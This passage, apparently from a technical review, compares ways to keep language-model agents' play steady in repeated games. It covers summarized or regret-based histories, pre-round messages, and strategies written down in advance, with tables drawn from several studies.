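A builder who does not want to rely on a theorem can start by changing the prompt. Goodyear and colleagues varied three features of the history that their GPT-4o drivers saw. The history was either a full transcript or a summary, it listed either payoffs or regrets, and it showed either everyone's choices or only the driver's own. Regret is how much more the driver would have earned on the best route. For example, a driver who is one of 17 on a route earns 20 points and would have earned 170 on the other route, so the regret is 150.

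They also ran a second game in which a free bridge joins the two routes. Taking the bridge is never worse than either alternative, so at equilibrium all 18 drivers use it, although each then loses 360 points instead of the 300 they would lose without the bridge. The table shows six of the eight combinations.

| History in the prompt | Two routes: spread in the number of drivers per route | With the bridge: average number using it |
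|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 7.26 | 4.74 |
| Full transcript, payoffs, own choices | 7.24 | 8.25 |
| Full transcript, regrets, everyone's choices | 6.71 | 9.90 |
| Full transcript, regrets, own choices | 7.99 | 17.52 |
| Summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 3.52 | 10.88 |
| Summary, regrets, own choices | 2.11 | 17.71 |

When one option is always best, telling drivers their own regrets is almost enough to steady play, even with a full transcript. This information does not help when drivers need to spread out, because everyone on the crowded route gets the same hint to leave. In that case, summaries made the main difference.

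Even with summaries, though, drivers shared the roads no better than chance. If eighteen drivers each tossed a coin, the spread would be 2.12, almost exactly the best result in the table. An average of 41% of them would take the emptier route, compared with about 40% of drivers with summaries. Still, summaries stopped the drivers from herding, which is a large improvement from a change that also shortens the prompt.

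Goodyear and colleagues compared the version in the last row with multiplicative weights and EXP3, two learning rules that use no language model. EXP3 is related to multiplicative weights but uses only the payoff of the route taken. With two routes, all three had similar payoffs, but the language-model drivers switched far less often. With the bridge, an average of about 14 drivers used it under either learning rule, compared with 17.71 of the language-model drivers.

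This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a prompt change against an external rule, but the comparison is biased in the prompt's favour. The rules draw a route at random every round, so near an even split their drivers switch about half the time. The researchers also chose the best of eight prompts. More importantly, neither rule used a language model's judgement, so the comparison did not test an agent that separates reasoning from updating.

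Calculating regret requires knowing the payoffs of the options an agent did not choose. A traffic simulator can compute these, but a negotiator usually cannot. Hiding other players' choices would also be a mistake in a negotiation, because the negotiator needs those choices as evidence.

*Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) compared ways of storing the history in a Prisoner's Dilemma of three to six rounds. The agents, built on Gemma 3 12B, either had no memory, kept the full transcript, or retrieved relevant passages from stored transcripts or summaries. Agents without memory reached the equilibrium less often, while the other three versions did about equally well. Retrieving summaries used less text than keeping the full transcript. Because the researchers had trained the agents to play the equilibrium and the games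 were very short, the results provide little evidence about whether untrained agents settle into steady play.

### Letting the agents talk first

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, exchanging one-sentence messages before each round cut the agents' average switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. Partners sent their messages simultaneously and did not have to do what they said. After correction for the number of tests, messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and increased it in five.

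| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Steadier | No clear change | Less steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% | 11.3% | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.7% | 18.2% | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 17.5% | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37.0% | 28.6% | 10 | 12 | 2 |

Most of the average effect comes from Qwen and Granite, which had switched almost every round. For Gemma and Falcon, switching fell by an average of only about 11 percentage points. Switching increased in five cases, all with prompts that described the game as a social or team interaction. The benefit is likely to be modest for agents that don't already alternate, and it is worth testing with the actual prompt.

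The messages made the agents repeat themselves and also led pairs to choose A together more often, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game. Each agent earned 0.4 to 1.0 more points per round.

Part of the effect may come from having any extra text in the prompt. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with different messages and calculated the model's expected switching rate. For Qwen, the partner's real message cut expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and unrelated text cut it by 7.4. But the same unrelated text increased switching by 8.2 points when the prompt presented it as the partner's message. Of the 12.9-point reduction from the real message, 4.2 points came from less drift in the action probabilities and 8.7 from more decisive choices. For Granite, the latest message had almost no immediate effect, so the model's much steadier play probably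 built up through earlier messages and the actions that followed them.

The effect of a message also depends on the partner's last move. After the partner played A, a self-interested message made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to switch than a cooperative one did. After the partner played B, it made Gemma 24.3 points less likely to switch.

Talking may not be enough when players need to choose different actions. Huh and Mohapatra's agents exchanged sensible messages in Chicken, where each player wants to do the opposite of the other, but they still struggled to reach either of the equilibria in which one player gives way. They succeeded only after the researchers added a separate, trained model that could write extra instructions for them. Ines and Tom could have the same trouble if they both announce the south road at the same time.

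In some settings, letting agents exchange messages would change the question under study. If firms discuss prices before setting them, for example, the experiment no longer tests tacit collusion. An opponent in a negotiation also has reason to lie, and ten-round games against a copy of the same model do not show how an agent copes with that.

### Writing the strategy down before play

An agent's strategy cannot drift if a program fixes it before the first round. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used a method that could supply such a strategy. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, they asked each model what it would do in the first round of a Prisoner's Dilemma and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They asked each question 50 times and used the share of cooperative answers as the model's probability of cooperating in that situation.

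The table shows how many of the 50 answers were cooperative for four of the five models. The last column gives the calculated result when two copies of each strategy play each other using these frequencies and one defects once by accident.

| Model | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting the partner | After both defected | After one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
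| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | They take turns defecting forever |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both defect forever |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Both cooperate again after about 10 rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Both cooperate again after about 4 rounds |

Claude's strategy is completely fixed, but after one slip both copies switch actions every round. The exploited copy retaliates while the other returns to cooperation, and then they swap roles. A fixed strategy therefore prevents drift but does not guarantee steady actions. GPT-4o's strategy produces steady actions after a slip, but earns 1 point per round instead of 3.

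A builder can see both problems before play starts and correct the table by hand. For example, if Claude cooperated 25% of the time after being exploited, instead of never, the alternation would end after four rounds on average. Pal and colleagues also checked mathematically whether each strategy was a Nash equilibrium when it played itself. All five were equilibria if the game went on forever, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's still were if the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round.

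The answers depend heavily on the prompt. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost every time. A builder should therefore ask the questions with the same instructions the agent will have when deployed.

Pal and colleagues did not test whether play would be steadier if a program carried out these strategies in place of the models. Their live games suggest that such a program may be unnecessary in a simple case. When all five models played each other and knew only that the game would last at least ten rounds, they cooperated throughout. When they knew it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round.

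The method also quickly becomes impractical, since remembering one round takes five questions and remembering two takes 21. A driver who gets a different traffic report every day could not list every case and would need a general rule.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Approach | Cost | What an auditor can inspect | Response to change | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer and plan | A model call each round, plus simulations | The chosen hypothesis and the simulated payoffs | Good if the list includes the new behaviour | Play eventually near equilibrium, if the assumptions hold |
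| Edited history | Less text than a full transcript | The prompt, but not the update | As fast as the model allows | Nothing |
| Messages | An extra model call per agent each round | The messages, which may be untrue | Fast, but sensitive to wording | Nothing |
| Strategy fixed in advance | All model calls come before play | The whole strategy | Only the responses already written down | No drift, though actions may still alternate |
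| Separated agent | A model call each round | The judgement, the rule and every change of strategy | Limited by the step size | A limit on each change of strategy |

Editing the history is the natural first step for almost any agent, because it takes no extra effort and works with the other approaches. It suits exploratory simulations in which occasional swings do little harm. Messages suit partners who both benefit from coordinating and are allowed to talk. A fixed strategy suits a short game with few actions, especially if someone has to approve the agent's behaviour in advance.

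Inferring and planning suits long relationships, such as that between a supplier and a buyer, in which today's move affects the other side's later behaviour. Sun and Li's rules are a poor substitute there because a mixed strategy over actions cannot express "cooperate until the other side defects". The case for the separated agent is stronger for a population of travellers, who cannot reward or punish one another, because a transport planner needs to know how much the strategy can change in a day.

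None of these studies compares its remedy with a separated agent in the same game. Goodyear and colleagues' two-route game would be a simple place to start. One group of drivers would read summaries of their own regrets, while the other would name the better route and leave Rule 1 to update their probabilities and code to draw the action. Switching rates would again penalize the rule for its random draws, so the relative gap would be a better measure. Coin tossing gives an average gap of about 0.07, which either design would have to beat to show that the model's judgement adds anything. Adding roadworks to one route halfway through would show which group adapts faster.
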